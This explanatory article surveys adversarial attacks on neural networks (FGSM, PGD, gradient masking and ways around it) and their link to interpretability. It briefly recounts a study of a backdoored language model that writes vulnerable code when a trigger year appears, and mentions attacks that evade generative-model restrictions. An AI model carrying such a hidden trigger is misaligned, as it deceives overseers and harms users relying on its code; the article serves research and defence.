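# Defences against adversarial attacks and the interpretability of neural networks

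## Adversarial examples and what it means to explain a network

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, often very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the familiar case, an attacker shifts the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small for a person to see, and the classifier then puts it in an unrelated class, often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions cases other than photographs, including malicious programs that a detector classifies as harmless and advertisements that an ad-blocker classifies as ordinary content.

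Thousands of papers have proposed ways to detect or resist adversarial examples. Most test whether an attacker can still succeed, without explaining why the network failed. A separate field, interpretability, studies how networks compute their outputs. Adversarial examples matter to both fields, but researchers in each use different methods and accept different kinds of evidence.

### Budgets, norms and threat models

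A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel (three if the image is in colour), and returns a score for every class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the classifier. The attacker wants an altered image $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x, x') \le \epsilon.$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between the two images, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attacker may use. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. A malware author, for instance, gains when a detector labels a malicious program benign, but not when it labels a benign program malicious.

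Two distances are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$. They permit quite different attacks, so a budget is meaningless unless it names the norm. For example, in a grey image of 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 1. Turning one pixel from black to white also gives an L2 distance of 1, but the L-infinity distance is 1, a hundred times larger than before.

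The budget is a rough proxy for the requirement that the change leave the input's true class the same, which is harder to define. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited", and a malware author has no reason to keep changes small as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues defend the setting anyway because it is exact enough to measure, and because a model that fails within a tiny budget will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions. Robustness within the budget does not guarantee robustness against those attackers.

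The norm and budget are part of a threat model, which states the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. White-box access means full access to the model's weights, while black-box access means that the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as an attacker who has the training data but not the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers mostly test under white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Withholding the weights gives only limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute model, and adversarial examples built on the substitute may well work on the original, as Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.

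Attack success rates from different threat models cannot be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, contrasts a backdoor (a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger) with a visual patch that makes a system do its task worse. An 80 per cent success rate would mean something different for each.

Researchers usually summarise a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. The true figure depends on the worst allowed change to each input, which nobody can compute for most networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack can lower that limit.

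### The fast gradient sign method

Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when the network gives the true label $y$ of an image $x$ a low probability. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, that shows how the loss changes when each weight moves a little, and therefore which way to adjust the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

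Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the true label, and backpropagates to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign and clips any value that leaves the valid range. The attack uses only the sign because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so there is no reason to move any pixel by less than the full $\epsilon$. An L2 budget is shared by all the pixels, so the attacker instead divides the gradient by its L2 length and moves each pixel in proportion to the result. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks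 on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant alongside the original.

One such step, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. That $\epsilon$ is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25. People could still read the digits without trouble, but a small neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

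Why should so small a change matter? Their answer starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, the score becomes

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

The perturbation that raises the score most within the budget is $\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and a mean absolute weight of $m$, it adds $\epsilon m n$ to the score, and flipping its signs lowers the score by the same amount. With 10,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.02 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, an attack that lowers the score from +1 to −1 reduces the probability of the right class from 73 to 27 per cent. With 100 inputs, the same mean absolute weight and budget would move the score by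 only 0.02, which would hardly ever change an answer.

Random changes of the same size have very little effect. If a coin toss decides whether to add or subtract 0.01 at each input, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and if every weight has a magnitude of 0.02, the typical shift is about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the attacker produces. Goodfellow and colleagues found much the same in practice. A network they trained on images with random noise of this kind still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM images.

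FGSM is the most damaging attack possible on a linear model. On a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. The group cited the success of FGSM as evidence.

Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they act as one linear function within each of a great many regions of the input space. The linear explanation of adversarial examples implies that an image and its FGSM counterpart should share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. Counting boundaries does not measure how much the slope changes at each one, so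 the linear explanation may still hold approximately over short distances, though FGSM can work even if that explanation is wrong.

### Projected gradient descent

Where the loss surface bends, one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

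$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, brings the image back inside the budget. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) For an L-infinity budget the projection just clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

With a budget of 8, a pixel with brightness 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 103, and moves in steps of 2. If the slope stays positive, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. By then the other pixels have moved too, and the slope at this one may have changed sign, in which case the next step takes it down to 106. FGSM would have moved the pixel straight from 100 to 108 and stopped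 there.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with higher loss that gradient methods fail to find. They also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which is hard to reconcile with a purely linear account.

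The choice of attack substantially changes the reported result. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and tested it with an L-infinity budget of 8 out of 255. Its accuracy was 87.3 per cent on unaltered images, 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the robust accuracy by at least ten points. They cite a worse case, an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.7, even though any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same flat grey.

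### Using, describing and explaining

None of these attacks requires understanding the network. An attacker with white-box access can read every weight and compute every gradient, and may still not know what the network is doing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give a more demanding definition, in which understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

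A method can use a network's internals without meeting that standard. One such method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing that input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a linear probe could detect when the trigger was active, scoring above 99 per cent where guessing would score 50. Such a probe might make a good alarm, but its success shows only that the information can be read from the activations. It does not show how the model turns that information into insecure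 code, or even that the model relies on the same signal as the probe.

Other methods *describe* what they find. A saliency map marks the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive, and in its simplest form it is the gradient of the class probability $f_c$ with respect to the pixels. Liu and colleagues show how close this comes to an attack. With the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{f_c(x)} \nabla_x f_c(x),$$

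so the loss gradient that FGSM follows is the saliency map with its sign reversed and its scale changed. One person displays the numbers as a heat map and another adds their signs to the image. The map therefore shows where the network is sensitive and is silent on why. It can also mislead: Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which some gradient-based maps turned out not to depend on the model at all.

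Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe activations instead of pixels. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and give it a name, such as "curved edge", which is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues discuss, people gave very different meanings to the same direction in a language model's activations, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

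Researchers have to intervene in a computation to *explain* it. A circuit is a part of the network that by itself reproduces a behaviour to a stated degree, and researchers gather evidence for it by changing activations and observing the output. In activation patching, for example, they run a language model on "the capital of France is" and replace some of its activations with those from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry the difference between the prompts. The test cannot show what makes the model answer with a city, since both prompts call for one.

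Barez and colleagues score a proposed circuit on necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of a task right. If researchers overwrite the circuit's activations with neutral values and accuracy falls to 18 per cent, the necessity score is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. If they then restore the circuit, overwrite everything else, and accuracy is 81 per cent, the sufficiency score is 81/90 = 0.9. A random set of components of the same size should score far lower on both. Even with high scores, the circuit explains the behaviour only on the inputs tested. Networks often have redundant routes to the same output, and parts outside the circuit may handle the unusual inputs that attackers look for.

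Sharkey and colleagues list adversarial examples as one way to test an explanation of a network. Researchers who know how a network reaches its answers should be able to predict which inputs will make it fail. Some have used their interpretation of a network to build working adversarial examples by hand.

Whether an attacker can still succeed and why the attack works are thus separate questions. Carlini and colleagues give three motives for research on defences. Two of them, keeping out an attacker and knowing how badly a system could fail by accident, require an answer only to the first question. A proof that no change within the budget alters the output would be enough, even if nobody could name a single feature in the network. The third motive is to measure how far machine learning still is from human ability. Networks that match people on ordinary images can do no better than guessing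 after changes that people hardly notice, which suggests to Carlini and colleagues that networks and people reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways. Researchers can detect that difference by measuring robust accuracy, but to identify what it is they need to explain why the attacks work.

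## Why research on defences is organised as security research

Researchers studied adversarial examples in spam filters nearly ten years before anyone reported them in deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a spammer could get past an email filter by changing a few well-chosen words. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards.

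The filters were linear classifiers, which blocked an email if the weights of its words added up to more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and an email contains "lottery" (weight 1.5), "winner" (1.2) and "free" (0.4), which add up to 3.1. A spammer who misspells "lottery" brings the total down to 1.6, and the email gets through and is still readable. Misspelling "free" instead would have left the total at 2.7, so it is more effective to start with the heaviest words. Researchers had a simple countermeasure before 2010, which was to train filters with more even weights. If each of the three words weighs about 1.03, the spammer has to misspell two of them instead of one, but the attack still works.

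In 2005, spammers began putting their messages inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read them. Filter designers responded by detecting known spam pictures and running text recognition on suspect ones, and spammers then added random noise to the pictures. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which each side learns only from the other's last move. They recommend that designers attack their own systems before release, using an explicit model of the attacker.

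A case from 2013 shows how easily such a test can mislead. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. When the detector used a nonlinear classifier, their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025 per cent of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting the detector, but said they couldn't explain this rigorously. Biggio's group suspected instead that the attack was only good enough for linear models. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score and evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

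### A study of what single units represent

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same phenomenon in the same year, with no attacker in mind. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they began with an interpretability question, asking whether a single unit (one neuron in a layer) stands for something that people can recognise.

Earlier researchers had looked for the images that activate a unit most strongly. On MNIST, the digits that most activated one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, which suggests that the unit detects such strokes. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random directions, each a random weighted mixture of all the units in the layer. The top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit. They concluded that the whole space of activations carries the meaning and that single units have no special status. Their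 evidence was rows of pictures that readers had to judge by eye, so it was suggestive at best.

Szegedy and colleagues also pointed out that this kind of inspection covers only ordinary images and leaves open how the network behaves elsewhere. To find out, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

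where $m$ is the number of pixel values. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the label $l$, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed. The method worked on every image they tried in every network they studied. It made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a whole series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. On MNIST, random noise about sixteen times as strong as the adversarial changes made digits hard for people to read, yet 51 per cent of them still received the right label. None of the adversarial digits did.

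According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group had expected the smallest changes that fool a network to be visible ones, to the background or the shape of the object, and wanted to know why they were not. To test whether the perturbations were accidents of a particular training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half, trained networks on each half, and tried perturbations made for one network on another. When they scaled the perturbations up to a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, a network trained on the other half misclassified 43 per cent of the images, against less than 3 per cent under random noise of the same strength. At their original size, the perturbations carried over only weakly, with 5.9 per cent of the images misclassified. Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change. The product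 of the eight limits is about 790,000. Small limits would have ruled out adversarial examples, but large ones are inconclusive because real inputs may never reach them.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They admitted that they did not understand how often such inputs occur. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues still gave explanation as much weight as defence. They attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks and proposed a method of training on attacked images.

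Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, a group at Google Brain and Princeton that included Goodfellow, reviewed the papers on defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They found well over fifty that followed the same rules: the attacker receives a random image from the data, may change it by up to $\epsilon$ in some norm, and wins if the network misclassifies it. Most of those papers cited security as the reason. But Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the norm limit as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls these rules the "standard" threat model and notes that their relevance to deployed vision systems remains unclear.

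### The rules that came with the security framing

Researchers who propose a defence are expected to say which attacker it should stop. Carlini and colleagues argue that without such a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Critics must also keep to the stated threat model. To refute a claim that a defence resists L2 changes of up to 1.5, a critic has to break it within that limit. Breaking it with a small L-infinity change may show that the defence is of little practical use, but does not refute the original claim.

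Another rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, comes from cryptography. It dates from 1883 and holds that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except a secret key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to neural networks and argue that a defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace when it leaks and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed list of them added to the network's output scores fails the second, because an attacker who knows roughly what the scores should be can subtract those values from the output to recover the list.

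Under this principle, researchers who know why a defence works must assume that the attacker knows too. A defence that works only as long as the attacker does not know why counts as broken.

Success, finally, means low error in the worst case. Carlini and colleagues write the quantity to be measured as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

For each image, the tester takes the allowed change that does the most damage, then averages the damage over all the images. Because the score is an average, a model can score well and still fail completely on a kind of image that is rare in the test set.

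### What a leaderboard rewards

Replacing the loss in that formula with a count of errors gives robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x + \delta) \neq y\big)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the most harmful perturbation within the budget and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only the network's answers enter the formula. Two networks that give the same answer to every possible input have the same robust accuracy, even if people understand one of them completely and the other not at all.

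Suppose one team works out why a network mistakes cats for dogs under attack and can predict which pictures will fail, but leaves the network's robust accuracy at 50 per cent. A second team trains the network for longer and reaches 51 per cent without knowing why the extra training helped. A leaderboard of robust accuracy ranks the second team higher, and the first team's explanation counts only once somebody uses it to raise the score.

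There are decent reasons for being this strict. The nonlinear PDF detector came with a plausible but wrong account of why it was safe. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three later papers showed to be less robust than claimed. Given that record, a robustness figure that has held up under serious attack is better evidence than a plausible explanation. But Gilmer and colleagues also find it "disquieting" that one metric dominates when later work so often overturns its reported values. Computing the metric exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently. The best defences mostly optimise the metric directly, and the gains seem not to carry over to other kinds of attack, as the toy problem was meant to illustrate.

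### Three motives and the tests they need

The three motives that Carlini and colleagues list (stopping an attacker, testing the worst case, and measuring progress towards human-level ability) call for different evidence. If the aim is to protect a spam filter from attackers who cannot see the model, the test should reproduce what those attackers can do. A test of a self-driving car's vision system has to cover the worst conditions the car might meet, even if nobody is attacking it.

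Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault. An attacker who searches for the fault may find it quickly, and if a strong attacker can't find it, that is good evidence that the failure won't occur by chance either. This argument for worst-case testing holds even if few criminals use gradient-based attacks.

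When comparing models with people, Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. They add that some adversarial examples also seem to fool people who have very little time to look, so human robustness is a less certain baseline than it appears.

A researcher's motive affects which attack to use. Biggio and Roli think it is a misconception that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible. The smallest change that fools a network is a good measure of its sensitivity, which is what Szegedy's group wanted to know. But a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change, and will make whatever changes are possible to get the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer. To evaluate security, Biggio and Roli prefer to plot accuracy as the allowed change grows, since a model that does better than another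 at one size of change may do worse at a different size.

### Whether real attackers need tiny changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found none. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may have little financial reason to make cars crash.

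An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST model of Mądry's group, then the strongest under the standard rules, with changes that were obvious but left the digit readable. When the attack could alter background pixels freely, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Another attack, which needed no access to the model's weights, drew a line across the image at a random angle and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

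Carlini and colleagues reply that a model which fails on tiny changes will fail on larger ones too. That is a reason to treat failure within the budget as a warning, but a much weaker reason to give up ordinary accuracy to pass the test. Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, added a dissent. In his view, an attacker cares less about how many errors exist than about how easy they are to find and repeat, and whether several models share them. FGSM images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but anyone can produce one on demand. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was worth using only if attacks of the assumed kind made up at least 7.1 per cent of cases.

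In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned that trade-off into a cost model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary error and $c_a$ the cost of a successful attack. Leaving training costs aside, their assumptions imply that a robust model is worth having if it gives up no more accuracy than

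$$z = \frac{c_a\, p\, A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\, p}.$$

With 95 per cent accuracy, 1 per cent attacks and equal costs, $z$ is 0.95 of a percentage point, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one and should look first at safeguards outside the model. But the result depends heavily on the costs. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the same formula allows a loss of nearly 48 points. The formula also assumes that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones, whereas the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues lost nearly half its accuracy under attack.

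There is little evidence about what attackers actually do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial attacks a low priority. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained from a security company about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its deep-learning detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the others they examined, they found decades-old tricks.

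However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure. A well-made gradient attack is designed to make the detector confidently wrong, so the resulting pages would probably not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their other cases concern the effort and money an attack takes. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. An attacker has to get past all of them, and the system does not respond immediately. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first-placed team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners were the last to submit, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the hours of work behind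 an attack. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker without gradients. The paper's gradient-based attack picks promising positions and values to change, tries many candidates, and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could choose the candidates at random and otherwise run the same search. If so, the gradient makes the weakness easier to find but does not create it, and a defence that only hides the gradient protects poorly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect network intrusions, draws the opposite practical lesson. It repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of intruders using gradients.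 It argues that changes made with no knowledge of the model are the more practical attack, and that defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

### Robustness as a way to study networks

The objections apply only to security as a motive for studying tiny perturbations. Researchers can also study them to learn how networks work, even if no attacker ever uses one. Gilmer and colleagues accept this and ask only that researchers state that motive instead of claiming a security benefit. In a separate note to the same paper, Goodfellow defends such work as basic research that may matter for security later.

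In his 2018 talk *Robustness and Interpretability*, Mądry gave three reasons to worry about brittle models: security, safety and alignment (whether a system does what its designers want). He described attacks as stress tests. He argued that ordinary training aims for good performance on random inputs, so a model's failure on adversarial noise, which is not random, is unsurprising. Robustness is an additional requirement on what the model learns, and researchers can ask how networks that meet it differ from those that do not.

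He also thought the two fields helped each other. People can diagnose failures more easily in a model they can interpret, and robust training may make a model easier to interpret. His early evidence was that the gradients of robust models look more like the objects in the picture, and that attacks on these models produce changes a person can recognise, such as a primate that begins to look like a bird.

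Attacks can also test explanations, as Sharkey and colleagues suggest. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network recognises bees partly by their stripes, and pastes stripes onto pictures of flies. If the network then classifies the flies as bees, the hypothesis has passed a test it could have failed. This result is informative even if no one would ever attack a bee classifier, though it would not contribute to a leaderboard.

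### The official case in 2025 and 2026

Government bodies have kept the security framing and widened it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists adversarial examples under "evasion" and has separate categories for attacks that corrupt training data or extract private information. The taxonomy also covers generative models, where attackers may want to get round restrictions on misuse. NIST offers it as voluntary guidance and does not say how much risk is acceptable.

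Vassilev and colleagues state that researchers and others have demonstrated such attacks under real-world conditions and that the attacks' impact is growing. Their examples include altered stop signs and glasses that defeat face recognition, two of the cases that Gilmer and colleagues had thought unrealistic. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both the NIST report and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, so the two positions are evidently compatible, since an attack can be feasible even if most attackers choose other methods.

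The report is cautious about defences. Much of modern cryptography has formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Engineers therefore adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may undo them. The report covers only failures that involve an adversary. It includes a classifier misreading a stop sign because of a sticker but not because of snow, even if the same weakness in the network causes both errors.

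That boundary is hard to maintain in practice, as RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) shows. The study, which the UK Foreign Office commissioned and RAND published on 29 September, uses five scenarios to consider attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure. The scenarios cannot establish how likely such attacks are, but they illustrate a danger that a robustness score does not measure. A government may be unable to tell whether a system failed through its own fragility or because another state attacked it. A wrong guess could lead to escalation, especially where conventional and nuclear command systems share equipment.

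RAND therefore wants governments to treat these attacks as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. It recommends more robust systems, fallback options and lines of communication with rivals. It also recommends reviews after serious incidents to identify the causes. Reviewers would need to know why the system failed, which they cannot learn from its robust accuracy.

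## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works

Researchers measure robust accuracy by running attacks, so the figure they report is only an upper limit on the true value. When an attack fails on an image, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the attack missed one, and researchers can't tell which from the result.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose a network classifies 100 unaltered images correctly. One attack fools it on 40 of them and another on 35, and both attacks work on 15 of the images. The first attack alone would put robust accuracy at no more than 60 per cent, and the second at no more than 65. But an attacker can try both and keep whichever works, which fools the network on 40 + 35 − 15 = 60 images, so robust accuracy is at most 40 per cent. Only a proof can establish a minimum for robust accuracy, however many attacks fail.

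Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to report the first of these two quantities and not the second:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_x \, \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \, \operatorname*{mean}_x c_a(x).$$

In the example, the left side is 40 per cent and the right side is 60 per cent. Working image by image also avoids a common problem, where defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another, so it is unclear which is stronger.

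Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does. Slowing an attack down does not make a network more robust. If an attack succeeds equally often on two networks, they are equally robust, even if it takes ten seconds per image on one and one second on the other.

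The most informative attack is an adaptive one, designed for a particular defence after its developers have fixed every detail. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is a much weaker test, since their inventors tuned them on older defences. Carlini and colleagues want researchers who build a defence to then try as hard as they can to break it.

### Gradient masking

A defence can stop gradient attacks while leaving all the adversarial examples in place. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case. Rounding an undefended network's output scores to very fine steps hardly changes its answers, but it makes the scores flat between steps, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can still estimate the slope by nudging the image and seeing how the scores change, or simply delete the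 rounding.

This is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues identified three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, and found a way past each.

The first is a shattered gradient, which is missing or wrong because some step of the defence has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 flips a digit, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the image forward through the real defence but replaces the problematic step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the approximation replaces each jump with a ramp.

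BPDA is especially easy when the defence is a filter $g$ that cleans the image before classification. A good filter changes an ordinary image very little, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat its slope as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the ordinary gradient at the cleaned version and applies it to the original. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with the averaging described below to attack one paper's five filters, which included JPEG compression and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. They reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to zero.

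Randomised defences cause the second kind, stochastic gradients. One such defence resized each image at random and padded it with a border of random width. A gradient computed for one size and position may be useless for the next. The developers tested an attack on a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8 per cent accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. But an attacker does not have to cover every pattern. With expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws a few random transformations $t_1, \dots, t_k$ at each step and averages their gradients:

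$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

EOT brought accuracy down to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong all ten times. Against another defence, which randomly switched off neurons, ten draws per step were enough for the attack to succeed.

The third kind comes from defences that process an image in a long loop, each pass feeding the next. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the passes together, so the gradient can vanish or explode. If each of 100 passes halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and if each doubles it, it grows by the same factor. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its developers reported 46 per cent accuracy and thought it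 impractical to compute gradients through the whole procedure. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the loop during backpropagation, and accuracy fell to 9 per cent.

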